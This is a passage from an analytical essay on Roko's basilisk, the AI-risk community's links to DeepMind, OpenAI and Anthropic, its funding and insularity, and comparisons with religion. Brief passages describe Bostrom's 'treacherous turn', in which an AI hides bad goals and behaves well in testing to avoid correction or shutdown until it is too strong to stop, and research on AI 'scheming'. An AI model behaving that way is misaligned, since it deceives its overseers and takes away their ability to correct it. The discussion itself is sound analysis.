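Roko reported that the idea had worried one person at the Singularity Institute so much that they had "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky replied within hours. He called Roko an idiot and wrote, partly in capitals, that thinking about a blackmailing superintelligence in enough detail is the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences that motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew the necessary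 detail, and wasn't sure that he did. In a notice quoted by Singler, he wrote that the original post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

The ban annoyed many users who had no interest in the argument. In a December 2010 thread, *Best career models for doing research?*, one user wondered why nobody had answered a comment, then found that a moderator had deleted it without notice. Another user had tried to stop the censorship with a threat. In *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*, this user said they had promised, seven weeks earlier, to raise existential risk by 0.0001% if LessWrong censored a post or comment, and had now done so. With nearly seven billion people alive, a real increase of that size in the risk of extinction would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Readers voted the post down to −75 points.

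For several years, outsiders got little help from LessWrong in understanding the story and relied mainly on RationalWiki, a site critical of the rationalists. Its editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme, when he was attacking it. *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014. The next year, the musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a video, and in 2018 Musk contacted her after thinking of the same pun, which led to their relationship. The ban lasted about five years, until LessWrong published its own account of the affair in October 2015.

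In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He said he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured would immediately publish it. He hadn't thought Roko's version was right, but he feared that some variant might work, and he thought nobody would benefit from reading any of them. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as saying the probability that a friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped it is about zero, and reports that he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

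Yudkowsky's 2010 comment largely supports this account, since in it he already rejected giving in to blackmail and doubted that anyone could make the threat work. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive "to do extremely evil things". Readers who concluded that he thought the idea might be dangerous were correct, but some also wrongly concluded that he and everyone else on the site agreed with Roko.

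### How many people believed it

According to LessWrong, commenters rejected the argument at the time, mostly because the AI would have no reason to follow through. The community's 2016 survey, which had a section on the basilisk, is better evidence. Of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion, 72% said the argument was incorrect. Another 23% accepted it but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. The remaining 5% (75 people) said it was correct, though eight of them had also said they didn't know what the argument was.

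About one in five survey respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of these said they worried about everything. When asked the longest time they had spent worrying about it, 47% said they never had, and another 47% said an hour or less. But 25 people had worried for a week or more, four of them for years. These numbers are small, and survey respondents may not be typical, but the answers show that a few people were truly distressed. A RationalWiki editor recalled starting the site's article on the basilisk because LessWrong readers kept sending emails about it. These readers knew the idea was silly but couldn't stop thinking about it, and they weren't allowed to discuss it on LessWrong.

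Later accounts describe more distress than the early ones did. A critic's blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, repeats a claim from *Slate* that the idea had brought several users "to the point of breakdown". Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares, and Yudkowsky's notice doesn't mention breakdowns.

Some critics also suspected that the basilisk was a way to frighten people into donating to Yudkowsky's institute. In the survey, people who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely to have donated, but they gave only about 5% of the money, roughly their share of respondents. People who worry about the basilisk probably worry about AI in general, which would explain why more of them donate.

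Members' comments are mostly jokes and complaints. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread about the 2014 comic, one member proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money. Another was grateful for the affair because it had shown him that Yudkowsky, whom he used to idolise, was "actually human". Several criticised how Yudkowsky had handled it, and some complained that he had recently expelled people from a Facebook group without warning after discussions of the *Slate* article. Yudkowsky replied that he had removed everyone he saw repeatedly making stupid comments, of which mockery about the basilisk was only one kind.

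A few people still think some version of the basilisk might work. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post, says Roko's AI is unlikely to exist but defends a variant. It advises anxious readers to stop reading before that part.

### Hell, heresy and taboo

In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, treats the episode as an example of "implicit religion", meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who don't consider themselves religious. LessWrong's members define their rationality partly by contrast with religion, yet one of them produced a story about an all-powerful judge who punishes the dead. Singler is interested in how such a community decides what counts as religious or secular, and leaves aside whether the argument is valid.

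In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls the idea "AI hell", "right down to the need to convert every nonbeliever on earth", and describes Yudkowsky as a kind of prophetic hero. He thinks people turn to such stories because they are afraid of death and of losing control. He also presents the basilisk's believers as a larger community than Way of the Future, a church for worshipping AI whose founder claimed a couple of thousand followers in 2023. The survey found 75 people who thought the argument correct, and they had no organisation, meetings or leader.

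The basilisk does resemble hell, but only in part. Christians who believe in hell generally think God's judgement is just, while Roko called his AI's punishment unjust and wanted to prevent anyone from building such an AI. The supposed need to convert people is an even weaker parallel. People who have never heard of the basilisk are safe from it, so a believer who cared about them would not tell them about it.

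The comparison with heresy and taboo is more convincing because it rests on what Yudkowsky did rather than what his readers believed. He founded a forum for free and careful reasoning, then declared an idea too dangerous to discuss there, deleted it, and banned further discussion. Defenders reply that this was one rejected post and one bad moderation decision, and LessWrong points out that critics have offered little evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban itself. The defenders are right about belief. But a single moderator could make that decision for everyone, and it took about five years to undo, so it is fair to criticize how much the community depended on him.

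The critic who repeated the claim about breakdowns argues that even if most doomers reject the story, it shows what powers rationalists attribute to a superintelligence. The story did frighten a few readers, because they already believed that a machine could recreate them, that the copy would suffer, and that choices could be linked across time. The four-step argument for AI doom requires none of these beliefs. It also concerns a machine that kills people out of indifference, whereas Roko's AI tortures them because it cares about humanity and wants to have saved it sooner.

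## From the forums to the AI companies: people, money and insularity

When Roko posted his basilisk in July 2010, the people who feared superintelligence had a website, a small institute in California and another at Oxford. Over the next eleven years, their friends, readers and donors helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that set out to build superintelligence. Founders and funders have confirmed some of these ties, while journalists and critics have inferred others.

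### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006. Thiel spoke there, and that year he offered to match donations to the institute up to $100,000. The speakers also included sceptics such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit while they were setting up DeepMind and looking for money. Hassabis has told interviewers that he caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, add that Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to Thiel. Their source is the reporter Cade Metz, who puts Thiel's investment at about £1.4 million.

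Legg also told an interviewer on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Torres, interviewed by Hendrix (2024) for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, says that Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because of ideas they had met in these circles. That is an inference, and at most a partial explanation. Hassabis, a chess prodigy who designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience, says he had wanted to build AI since his teens.

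### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's institute began with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift until then, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of the gift paid a few researchers for three years, and at first they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. In the early 2010s Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the others and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

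The book gives the four-step argument its fullest academic form. It also introduces the "treacherous turn": a weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off, but it loses that reason once it is too strong for them to stop. Good behaviour in testing is therefore poor evidence of good goals. Like Vinge, Bostrom doubts that a clever enough machine would stay confined. He also warns that simple instructions could misfire. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

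Bostrom also argued that if AI improves quickly enough, the first project to succeed could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and shape the future alone. He warned that rival teams would skimp on safety to get there first. But his argument also gives readers who accept it a strong reason to enter the race, because they would want the winner to be trustworthy and most people trust themselves.

Bill Gates and Musk praised it. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The institute also trained people the companies later hired. Ough names Jan Leike, who helped create the method of training chatbots on human feedback, led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Critics objected that few people at Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes had a technical background in AI, but Campos and Schiff note that researchers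 still use much of the vocabulary the institutes developed, including "alignment".

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. The institute had just held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark. That May, Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December. The email came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company. It is the best evidence of Altman's motives, since he wrote it in private before OpenAI existed, though he was also trying to win over a rich backer.

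Much later, in a 2023 Twitter post quoted by Religion News Service, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The post is a primary source, but Altman was needling a man who wanted OpenAI closed, so I wouldn't rely on it to judge how much Yudkowsky mattered.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. His statements from 2015 support a weaker claim, that he had read Bostrom, took the danger of AI seriously and didn't want Google to have the technology to itself.

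A group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. The best source on their ties to effective altruism is a web page about a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed there that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president and Karnofsky's wife, and Religion News Service reports that he joined the company in 2025.

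Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". The friendships, the marriage and the early money are beyond dispute, but the label is a judgement about what guides the company now. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism. Her denial is convenient, since the association had become embarrassing by then. But Amazon and Google had invested billions, so Anthropic no longer depended on its first backers.

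### The money

Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), it began in 2011 as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and had made AI safety a priority by 2016. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, in the magazine Transformer, gives the most recent total for Coefficient Giving's AI grants and discloses that the organization is the magazine's main funder.

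A second large funder seemed to have arrived in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made billions from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* reports that the fund gave out $132 million in four months. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's whole team resigned, saying that the fund probably couldn't honour the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

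| Date | From | To | Amount | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to mid-2010s | Thiel | Singularity Institute (MIRI) | About $1.6 million in gifts | The institute's donor list |
| About 2010 | Thiel | DeepMind | About £1.4 million invested | Metz's reporting |
| 2015 | Musk | AI safety research | $10 million gift | The Future of Life Institute's announcement |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million grant | The funder's grant page |
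| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million invested | Anthropic's announcement |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | 262 grants | $132 million, about $32 million of it for AI safety | Longterm Wiki |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | About $500 million invested | FTX's bankruptcy case |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Many organisations, not all working on AI | About $51 million in grants | Tallinn's own accounts |
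| Since January 2024 | Coefficient Giving | Work on "navigating transformative AI" | More than $205 million in grants | Transformer |

Bankman-Fried invested about sixteen times as much in Anthropic as his fund gave to AI safety research. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because he hoped to profit from Anthropic. Still, a good deal of the money from people worried about AI went to companies building AI.

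The computing needed to train one leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which might be more than Coefficient Giving's total grants since 2024. But the foundation has a great deal of influence over what alignment researchers study, because government agencies have shown little interest in the field and a non-profit that loses the foundation's support has few other sources of money.

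### The study of an "epistemic community"

The FTX money prompted the most detailed academic study of the field, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had kept meeting members of this tight-knit group, and she wanted to see how sudden wealth would affect it.

The study's central claim is that the communities around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", according to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked. An epistemic community is a network whose members share values and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge. The term is neutral. Political scientists have used it for the atmospheric scientists who persuaded governments to protect the ozone layer.

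The team started from the Future Fund's grants and asked who did this work and how they had come to it, Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. It then examined four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge:

- *Forums and career advice.* The website 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It gave AI safety a high rank and listed jobs in it, including jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.
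- *Forecasting.* Members predict when powerful AI will arrive and state their p(doom).
- *Research papers.* Much of the work appears on web forums without peer review, and writers build on one another's posts very quickly.
- *Prize competitions.* Funders offer money for solutions or arguments. In 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI.

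These activities strengthen one another. A forecast makes the problem urgent, the career site sends recruits to work on it, the recruits write research, and the research informs the next forecast. Most of the people Ahmed's team came across had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, and had studied computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics. Some were philosophers. She found most of those she interviewed very earnest. Some wore effective altruism merchandise while telling her they just liked the community.

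The study explains well how the field reproduces itself, but it started from grants made by an effective altruist's fund, so it was bound to find many effective altruists. It also found some outsiders, such as computer science professors who used a grant to get out of teaching for a term and never asked about the ideas behind it. The study covers only one community, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other specialism. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had found many of the issue's papers too negative or too sweeping, and that they wanted to push back against this. They may have been right to, but critics of AI safety complain about the same kind of friendly reviewing in that field.

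Ahmed also told Hendrix that the community has the opposite of a culture of disclosure, and that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. The record is mixed, since one of the community's foundations did disclose who shared a house with its director, which few foundations would do. But in 2022 Gleiberman asked the Centre for Effective Altruism whether it had bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, for about £15 million. The centre asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, and she got the answer from the land registry.

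Gleiberman argues more broadly that effective altruism has had a public face and a different core from the start. The public face, focused on malaria nets and deworming pills, attracted recruits and gave the movement credibility. The core, which she traces to the transhumanists, cared most about AI and existential risk. She spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part, and based her paper on 4,836 texts. She found that Toby Ord was working at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he thought of Giving What We Can, a pledge to donate to the world's poor, and that Bostrom helped create its first logo. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and then come round to existential risk.

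This is good evidence that the movement's leaders were concerned about AI early on, but weaker evidence that they planned to mislead people. Almost everything Gleiberman cites was public, and people who ask how to do the most good can sincerely move from malaria to AI as they hear new arguments. She doesn't doubt the leaders' sincerity. She chose not to interview them because she expected them to be more candid online, which is reasonable, but it means she has to infer their intentions from what they posted.

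### How closed is the field?

Transformer, which is itself close to this community, criticises its insularity. In its account, researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often work, live and sleep with people from the same small group, which includes both their funders and employees of the companies they study. Its main example is METR, a non-profit that tests the leading companies' models for dangerous abilities. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from those companies, and it hired others from Coefficient Giving and related groups. It grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties can be a problem even if everyone acts in good faith, because a tester who finds a friend's model unsafe has to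 tell the friend so.

Groupthink is harder to demonstrate. Transformer cites a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with the study of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers read too much into chimpanzees' signs because they badly wanted the animals to talk. The paper points out that a small, overlapping group produces most of the scheming results. It treats the risk as serious and calls for stricter experiments for that reason.

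Some evidence suggests that outsiders rarely check the field's work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously. Navaie coded this small pilot alone and had no comparison group, so the study doesn't show that alignment researchers are worse than the rest of machine learning.

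Members of the field reply that academia shut them out first. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described AI safety as a nascent community without a conference of its own. Academia's rejection explains why the field built its own forums and funders, but not why it kept to them once universities became interested. Krueger has collected the reasons that researchers outside academia give for not publishing in the usual places, including that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

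In the case of the Oxford institute, both sides were at fault. The philosophy faculty judged people by their papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", a former assistant director told Ough. The institute's staff found the university's paperwork unbearable and felt frozen out when Oxford stopped them from hiring in 2020. But one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has written that the institute's uncooperativeness constantly did it serious harm.

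A second reply is that every young field is small, and that academics in established fields also marry each other. This is a fair answer to concerns about friendships and shared assumptions, but it is less reassuring about METR, because people in young fields rarely have to judge whether their friends' products might kill people.

The strongest reply is that outsiders now do much of the work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 on safety alone and another 609 on both safety and ethics. More than 9,600 people had written only on safety, far too many to all know one another socially in Berkeley. Many of them study subjects such as robustness and may never have read LessWrong.

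The same paper also supports the critics, since 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. But ethics researchers were almost as insular as safety researchers, with 68.2% of their collaborations inside their own group compared with 73.5%. About half of the people with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects. The study leaves out forum posts and unreviewed papers, so it misses the most closed part of the field.

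For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the AI safety community's standard views than expected. When asked about the community's mistakes, some named insularity and some named its support for the leading AI companies.

### Did the people who warned of a race help to start it?

Torres told Hendrix that "the very people who are screaming about AGI doom" are largely responsible for the predicament. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google, DeepMind's owner, and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI. Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Christiano and Leike's work on human feedback helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

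The sequence is well documented, but Torres's further claim that we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now without these ideologies is much harder to believe. Hinton's group at Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither group came out of LessWrong, and other companies would probably have combined these discoveries before long. The worried investors and founders more plausibly affected when it happened, who led, and how openly the leaders aimed at superintelligence.

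Those who joined or founded laboratories give much the same defense. If someone is going to build the technology anyway, they say, people who take the danger seriously should be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable systems and influence everyone else's standards. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of their sale to Google in 2014. Christiano has argued that cruder training methods would have served the companies nearly as well as his, and that alignment research needed to start with something simple.

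Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about access, since outsiders can't study a model that a company keeps to itself. But each new company can reuse the argument by citing the ones before it. OpenAI justified itself by pointing to Google, and Anthropic could point to both. Transformer accuses the companies of "safety-washing" because they warn of catastrophe and then present their own haste as the remedy. For people who believe the warning, the charge is more serious than hypocrisy, because if the danger is as great as they think, helping to bring it forward by even a year or two was a terrible mistake.

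Yudkowsky agrees about OpenAI, and has described its launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. Tallinn is less certain about his own part. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic cared more about safety than its rivals, but that he wasn't sure it, or anyone, should be working with something so dangerous.

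## Apocalyptic AI and Secular Solstice: is the movement a religion?

Some critics think faith holds this circle together more than friendship or money does. Torres calls its outlook a secular religion, others call the group a cult, and Roko's basilisk reminded Epstein of hell. The most detailed comparison between AI and religion predates these disputes and concerns people who expected AI to save them.

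### Geraci's optimists

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that the writers in both groups feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out in detail the parallel between religious apocalypses and the ideas of Geraci's main subjects, Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, God will soon defeat the evil powers that make good people suffer. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the problem is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. They expect us to upload our minds, which will then live forever as software and spread across the universe.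 They also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them. Evolution takes God's place in this story, because both men consider the outcome inevitable as well as good. Kurzweil relies on his "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture improve exponentially.

Geraci's evidence comes mostly from what these authors wrote. Kurzweil is an easy case because he calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written that we need a new religion. For a 2010 book also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. The parallel is close for Moravec and Kurzweil but looser for others on Geraci's list. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

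He also argues that these hopes result from the Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture. He points to Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and where people more readily think of a robot as having a spirit. The comparison is suggestive, but it is only one example, and people who don't want to die could hope for a better body without getting the idea from St Paul.

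Most of Geraci's subjects were not worried about AI. Moravec thought companies would stop making antisocial software because it would sell poorly. Hugo de Garis, who predicted a terrible war over whether to build godlike machines, was an exception. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) appeared after many people had begun to associate AI with human extinction, but the features it lists still come from Moravec and Kurzweil. The table shows which of these features the doomers share.

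| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil | AI doomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | The body limits the mind and then dies | Companies are building something they can't control |
| What will change the world | God, soon | Evolution and faster computers, soon | Superintelligence, which many expect soon |
| Is a good outcome certain? | Yes | Yes | No, and the likeliest outcome is a bad one |
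| The new world | God's kingdom | A universe full of thinking machines | None, unless someone solves alignment |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic ones | Robots, then software | Not part of the warning |
| Who is saved | The righteous | People who upload, and perhaps the dead | Probably everyone or no one |

The most important difference is that doomers have no guarantee of salvation. The Book of Revelation was good news for the Christians who first read it, and none of them would have campaigned to prevent the Last Judgement. Doomers expect nobody to rescue them, and they want governments to prevent the catastrophe.

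The pattern fits better in other ways. Many doomers think that one event in the near future will decide everything, and that few people understand this. Those who are also transhumanists, such as Yudkowsky, still hope for much of what Moravec promised, but they don't consider it certain, because someone would have to solve alignment first. This hope resembles the religious hope of heaven, but it comes from transhumanism, and people can accept the warning about AI without being transhumanists.

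### Thelot's six stages

Thelot applies a longer, six-stage template directly to the doomers. It begins with a soiled state, in which people are unhappy with the world. They receive a prophecy of what is coming, then suffer a tribulation of war, famine or collapse. Humanity's survival is at stake until God or some greater wisdom intervenes and a utopia begins. In the AI version, our bodies and minds are flawed, and the prophecy is that AI will free us from them. Mass unemployment is the tribulation, misaligned superintelligence threatens our survival, researchers intervene by solving alignment, and we live for ever in a digital world. Thelot also compares superintelligence to the Antichrist because both would pretend to be good while gathering power, which is a fair description of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

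But the six stages come from different people. The prophecy and the utopia belong to optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat to survival belongs to the doomers. Thelot distinguishes the two camps but says that in the doomers' story the cataclysm is inevitable and paradise can't arrive without it. In fact, doomers think we could avoid the cataclysm by not building the machine, and that no paradise would follow if it came.

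The template is also very broad. Thelot's own example of a secular intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and one probably killed off the dinosaurs. A story about a real danger can fit the template, so fitting it is not a sign that a danger is imaginary. Thelot nevertheless concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy.

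Thelot is more convincing on who would benefit from a technological paradise. People who can't afford to upload their minds or leave the planet would presumably stay behind, and AI systems already treat some groups worse than others. This is a good objection to the paradise Kurzweil predicts, but a much weaker one to the warning that AI would kill rich and poor alike.

### Two definitions of religion

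Scholars define religion either by its content or by its function. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined it by content, as belief in spiritual beings. The sociologist Émile Durkheim put more weight on its function of uniting people into a moral community through shared beliefs and rites concerning sacred things.

Some groups are religions on either definition. In 2018 Geraci spoke at a conference on AI and the apocalypse in Bedford, England, held in the grounds of the former Panacea Society. Geraci and Robinson describe how its founder, Mabel Barltrop, declared herself the daughter of God in 1919. Her followers bought houses near her and believed Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden. They also posted squares of linen carrying her breath to people, who put them in water to cure their illnesses. The last member, who was still waiting for Jesus to return, died in 2012.

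Judged by what they believe, the AI doomers are not a religion. They expect a machine that runs on chips and electricity and obeys the laws of physics. Surveys of LessWrong's readers show that most are close to certain there is no God. Great power doesn't make a thing supernatural, though Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who founded the AI church Way of the Future, asked what else, besides a god, you would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He also told the US tax authorities that his church would worship its AI, whereas doomers don't want anyone to build one.

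Epstein bases his argument on the function of religion. He argues that people evolved religious patterns to cope with their anxieties about life, death and the future, and that the technology industry keeps reusing them. One of his examples is Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who sells health supplements and says the Christian resurrection and the singularity are the same thing in his mind. When they spoke, Cannon was 48, the age at which his father died of cancer. Epstein, whose own father died of cancer in his fifties, sympathises. As a humanist chaplain, he doesn't use "religion" simply as an insult.

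Epstein's explanation suits Cannon better than it suits the doomers, because a story that consoles people about death should not end with everyone dying. Epstein might answer that people also like to feel in control of their fate, and that doomers can feel they are helping to save the world. That may be true of some. But sceptics also have a comforting belief, that nothing terrible will happen, so if motives were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit both.

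A definition of religion by function is also broad enough to include football clubs and political parties, which give people rituals, a community and a sense of purpose. Meeting such a definition doesn't show that a group's beliefs are wrong.

### Secular Solstice

Secular Solstice, the rationalists' main holiday, is the best test of the functional definition because its founder set out to create a ritual. Raymond Arnold, a web developer and former Catholic who had become a humanist, held the first one in December 2011. Arnold and 19 friends squeezed into a New York apartment lit by plasma balls, oil lamps and lightsabers, according to Hayden Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*. Arnold says discovering the rationalists had greatly expanded "how much sacredness I could feel". He hoped atheists and sceptics everywhere would adopt the holiday. It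 has remained largely a rationalist one, though people now celebrate it in several American states, Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Russia.

A Secular Solstice evening moves from light to darkness and back, while songs and speeches take the audience through humanity's past, present and future. On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people filled a music venue in Berkeley for a production with a live band and the 28-member Bayesian Choir. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI. The event began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", and one speaker later described having a dead friend frozen. The organisers dimmed the chandeliers a little more with each sombre item.

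At the darkest point Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and whispered, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He told the audience that this could be the last Solstice. The lights then came up during a series of more defiant songs. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read a version of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the atomic bomb, adapted to urge people to let AI find them working, teaching, singing and playing with their children. Yudkowsky stood up from his seat and said that going insane because the world is ending is "a skill issue". The evening ended with Arnold's song "Five Thousand Years", in which humans have left the Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun.

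Arnold accepts some of the religious language and has described his job in the community as that of a "village priest". He had left the planning to others for years but returned in 2025 because AI was advancing so fast and he wanted people to look at extinction as something near and real. He later told Royster that this was important to do once but would be unhealthy as a habit. In feedback, a small minority said the event alienated or annoyed them, while many more found it moving. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the choir, said Solstice felt like something sacred to her. She also said she was "not as doomy as Ray", though she found his fear plausible.

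Solstice therefore serves a religious function for at least some of the people who go, but its content is secular. A traditional reading for the moment of darkness is Yudkowsky's essay "Beyond the Reach of God", which argues that nothing in the universe will step in to protect humanity from its mistakes. A longtime organiser of smaller Solstices in Boston considers this the emotional core of the event, and contrasts it with the Christian teaching that everything will be all right in the end. Some rationalists still find the event too churchlike. When the Berkeley gathering was smaller, a local church would have been an ideal venue, but many people objected to its large cross, which nobody could move.

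Jeffrey Heninger works at an AI safety office, lives in a rationalist group house and goes to church every week. He went to an earlier Berkeley Solstice because several people wanted his opinion of it, and he at once recognised its form as that of a plain American Protestant service. He wished the organisers had said so on stage, as many of them do in private. Its message seemed to him almost the reverse of a Christian one. In his tradition, hardship can make people humble and turn them towards God, but at Solstice he saw the darkness give way to pride, as humanity resolved to solve all its problems by its own efforts.

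Heninger was also struck by hearing about the danger of AI and then singing about a future that AI would bring, with uploaded minds and a dismantled sun. He thinks hope for this future motivates many of the people who build dangerous systems. He suggests that people who believe their hopes are killing them should perhaps have different hopes.

His most serious complaint is that the speakers treated the claim that AI might kill everyone as something everyone present already knew, instead of arguing for it. He guessed that the median person in the room put the probability at about 25%, well below what some of the speeches implied. This complaint matters more than whether Solstice counts as a religion. Singing in the dark for two hours with friends and colleagues is a bad way to find out whether an opinion is true, and it can make the opinion harder to give up. Even so, Tchetchetkine can help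 lead the choir while saying openly that she is less worried than the founder.

### Failed prophecies

Some critics go further and argue that the resemblance to religion is evidence against the warning. They reason that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, so this one probably is too. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions. If you knew only that 200 had failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, would give the next one a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%.

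Geraci doesn't make this argument. He says that the promises of Apocalyptic AI are important for public debate "whether or not they are plausible". The calculation is weak because it treats all predictions of the end as the same kind of thing. A date that a preacher works out from the Book of Daniel is very little evidence about whether an engineer is right about a machine.

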